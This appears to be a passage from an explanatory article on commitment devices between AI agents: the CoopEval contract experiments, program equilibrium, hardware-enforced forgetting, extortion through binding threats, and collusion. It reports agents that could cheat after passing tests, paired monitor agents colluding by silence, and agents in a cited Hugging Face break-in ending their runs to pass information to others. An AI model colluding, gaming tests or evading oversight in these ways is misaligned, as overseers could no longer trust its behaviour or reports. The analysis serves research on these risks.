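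Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned most. Without a mechanism, the achieved gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent as users abandoned the more cooperative models. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, the gain rose to at least 99 per cent. This is encouraging because it means competition between models need not destroy cooperation. However, users in the simulation could choose only among the same six models, and nobody had built any of these to defeat the mechanism.

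### Contracts the agents wrote themselves

The agents in CoopEval had to design their own contracts. Each agent proposed a payment or charge for every possible move, then voted for as many of the proposals as it liked. A lottery settled ties, and the winning contract took effect only if every player signed it. The agents chose their mediators by a similar vote.

Most of the contracts were well designed. In the public goods game, 94 per cent would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent would have, and the shortfall was due to Qwen. The trust game was harder, perhaps because the investor and the partner face different temptations. Claude's proposals succeeded 83 per cent of the time in that game, and the other models' proposals between 50 and 67 per cent.

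The group needed only one good contract proposal, provided the agents recognised it. In most of the games, players unanimously approved at least one proposal 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and they signed the winning contract even more often. Mediators did less well, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a sound mediator was available.

A contract can also redistribute the gains from cooperation. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned 1.78 on average, more than the 1.50 each player gets when all cooperate. Claude earned 0.85, less than the 1.00 each player gets when all defect. Claude's figure is very uncertain because each combination was run only three times, but Tewolde and colleagues also observe that Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts. Before signing a contract, an agent needs to check how it divides the gains as well as whether cooperation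 is worthwhile.

All these results assume perfect enforcement. The experimental system recorded every move and collected every payment without dispute, and the points had no value outside the game. The experiments show that current models can understand and use a reliable device, but they don't show that anyone can build an equally reliable one for a business deal.

### Programs that read each other

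In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a commitment device that needs no payments or later rounds. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before making its move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest example for the prisoner's dilemma has one rule. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. With the exploiter's payoffs, the results are:

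| Other program | Exact-copy program gets | Other program gets |
|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | 4 | 4 |
| Always defects | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 6 | 0 |
| The same program with one extra space | 2 | 2 |

If both players submit the exact-copy program, neither has a reason to change. Any different program makes the other side defect, so the player that changed gets at most 2 instead of 4. Two exploiters can therefore cooperate in a single meeting, although neither would if it chose its move directly.

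This is fragile, as the last row shows, because two programs that behave identically can still defect against each other if a programmer adds a space or renames a variable. Two companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and an update by either would end their cooperation. The program also exploits programs that always cooperate.

A sturdier program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain that this program can never be cheated, because it cooperates only after finding a proof, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

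Two such programs can cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to decide first. Take the statement "these two programs cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can itself prove that a short enough proof would make the statement true. In a theorem published in 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. A proof that the two programs cooperate therefore exists, and both will find it and cooperate if the limit on proof length is generous enough. Andrew Critch and colleagues worked out this version with limited proofs in 2022.

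Duclaux and colleagues proved what happens when this cautious program meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other. The same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because the cautious program would then have proved that the trusting one cooperates when it in fact defects. Both searches therefore fail, and by default the cautious program defects and gets 6, while the trusting one cooperates and gets 0.

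Researchers have tried this approach with language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submit Python programs that read and respond to each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces the formal proof with a language model that reads the other program and judges what it will do. This is more practical, but the model can misjudge the program, and an opponent could write code to mislead the model.

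A short program is also much easier to inspect than a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like text and that companies usually keep secret. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They proved that transparency makes no difference if each player can always change its program's move without changing what the other player sees. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then fails, as it would if the programs had no information about each other.

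Testing an agent before a deal can fail if the agent can distinguish the tests from the real deal, because it can pass every test and then cheat. In the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency led to more cooperation, but these used simple programs in a prisoner's dilemma rather than commercial agents.

### Promises to forget

Rivals may be unable to settle a dispute without showing each other secrets, but a person who has seen a secret cannot promise to forget it. Schlegel and Sun (2025) argue in *Conditional Recall* that software can make such a promise.

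The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can certify which program is running inside, so before sharing a secret, a party can check that the program will delete it after the negotiation. The agent inside examines the secret, negotiates, and reports only the result.

Schlegel and Sun apply this to war. Two states might settle if each knew the other's strength, but a state that displays its weapons helps an attacker plan. Suppose each sends a general to inspect the other's bases and negotiate, and each general then forgets what he saw. Human generals can't forget on demand, but AI agents examining military data perhaps could. The result would still reveal something, however. If an agent came back demanding large concessions, its government could infer that the other side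 had looked weak.

Forgetting can also benefit the party that forgets. In another of their examples, a shop sells the same item to a customer on two days. The customer's value for the item is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If the shop remembers him, its best plan is to charge $30 on the first day and raise the price to $60 only if he buys. A customer who foresees this buys on the first day only if he values the item at $60 or more. The shop then earns $90 from 40 per cent of customers, $30 from another 30 per cent, and nothing from the rest, an average of $45. If it could commit to forgetting him, it would charge $50 on both days and earn $50 on average.

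The promise is reliable only if the hardware is secure, and attackers have extracted secrets from sealed environments of this kind by measuring how long operations take or watching which parts of memory a program uses. The certificate covers only what happens inside the environment, so a copy of the secret kept elsewhere would survive. Schlegel and Sun offer theory and examples but did not test whether agents would negotiate better under these conditions.

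### Which historical supports have a counterpart

Most of what made promises between governments believable has some equivalent for agents, but researchers have tested only part of it.

| Historical support | Counterpart for agents | What differs for software | Status of the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly first move | Passing up a profitable chance to cheat in an early deal | An operator can have one copy behave well while another cheats | Analogy only |
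| Repeated dealings | A lasting identity with a record of past conduct | An operator can reset the agent, rename it or change its weights | Tested: repeated play helped much more than reputation |
| Collateral | A deposit, or a payment due on breach | The operator bears the loss, and the holder can take part of the money | Payments tested; deposits an analogy only |
| Monitor | Logs, outside auditors and readable code | A system can record every act, but its owner may alter the log | Code-reading tested; outside monitors an analogy only |
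| Authority to bind one's side | A signed mandate from the owner, with limits | The owner can override the agent or replace it at any time | Cancelling promises tested; binding the owner an analogy only |

Good behavior in a first step that requires a sacrifice, as in the two-step example, is informative only if the same party takes the second step. An operator could break this continuity by changing the agent's weights or instructions between the steps.

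Observers of diplomacy have to decide whether a broken promise should damage the reputation of the leader or the state. For an agent, it could damage the reputation of the account it used, the model it runs on or the company that operates it. An account is easy to replace, and thousands of copies of a model may be running for companies that had nothing to do with the breach. The operator is usually the best choice, because it gives the instructions and would find it hardest to start again under a new name. CoopEval did not have this problem because each player kept a fixed identity.

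Like Shimon Peres in London, an agent may also sincerely promise something that its principal then refuses to do. The office-chat study by Wei and colleagues tested whether agents knew who could cancel their promises, but an agent that knows this still can't stop its owner from switching it off. A deposit or payment contract offers some protection, because the owner can override the agent but can't recover the money, as long as the owner doesn't control whoever holds it.

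### Threats, collusion and whoever runs the device

An agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose one player publishes a program that it cannot change afterwards. The program cooperates two thirds of the time with a program that always cooperates, and defects against every other program. The other player gets at most 2 if it resists. If it submits the program that always cooperates, it gets 4 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of about 2.67, so it does better by giving in. The player that made the threat then averages about 4.67, more than it would get if both players always cooperated.

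This gives each side a reason to commit first. If both publish such programs at the same time, each program detects that the other does not always cooperate, so both defect and each side gets 2. Extortion and destructive standoffs could therefore be more common in a world with strong commitment devices than in one where agents can always change their minds.

Forgetting offers a partial defence against extortion. Schlegel and Sun describe a gang that kills shopkeepers who pay too little, because its reputation for killing makes later victims pay more. If all the shopkeepers could visibly forget its killings, a killing would no longer frighten the next victim, and a rational gang would accept smaller payments. But agents that forgot threats in this way would also forget who had broken promises, and so could not retaliate.

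Cooperation between agents can also harm everyone else. Suppose a company has two agents check each other's work, and each would gain by reporting the other's mistakes. If both would still prefer that neither reported, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means staying silent. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, and suggest that designers may need to limit what such agents can learn about each other. They cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Reports describe agents that ended their own runs to get information for others.

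A designer therefore has to decide which agreements a device should support. Suppliers and customers may benefit if their agents can inspect each other's code, but a company that relies on one agent to supervise another should probably keep those two from doing so. Withholding commitment devices would not be enough to prevent collusion, since the Hugging Face agents cooperated without any formal contract.

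Whoever runs a commitment device gains power over everyone who uses it. Schlegel and Sun note that an auctioneer who can profit from what the bidders reveal may not follow the announced rules, and the same applies to a mediator. Even an honest operator may sometimes fail to collect a transfer, so the transfer has to be larger, just as a deposit must be larger when the judge is imperfect. No transfer is large enough to deter exploitation if the exploiter's own company runs the system and can cancel the payment.
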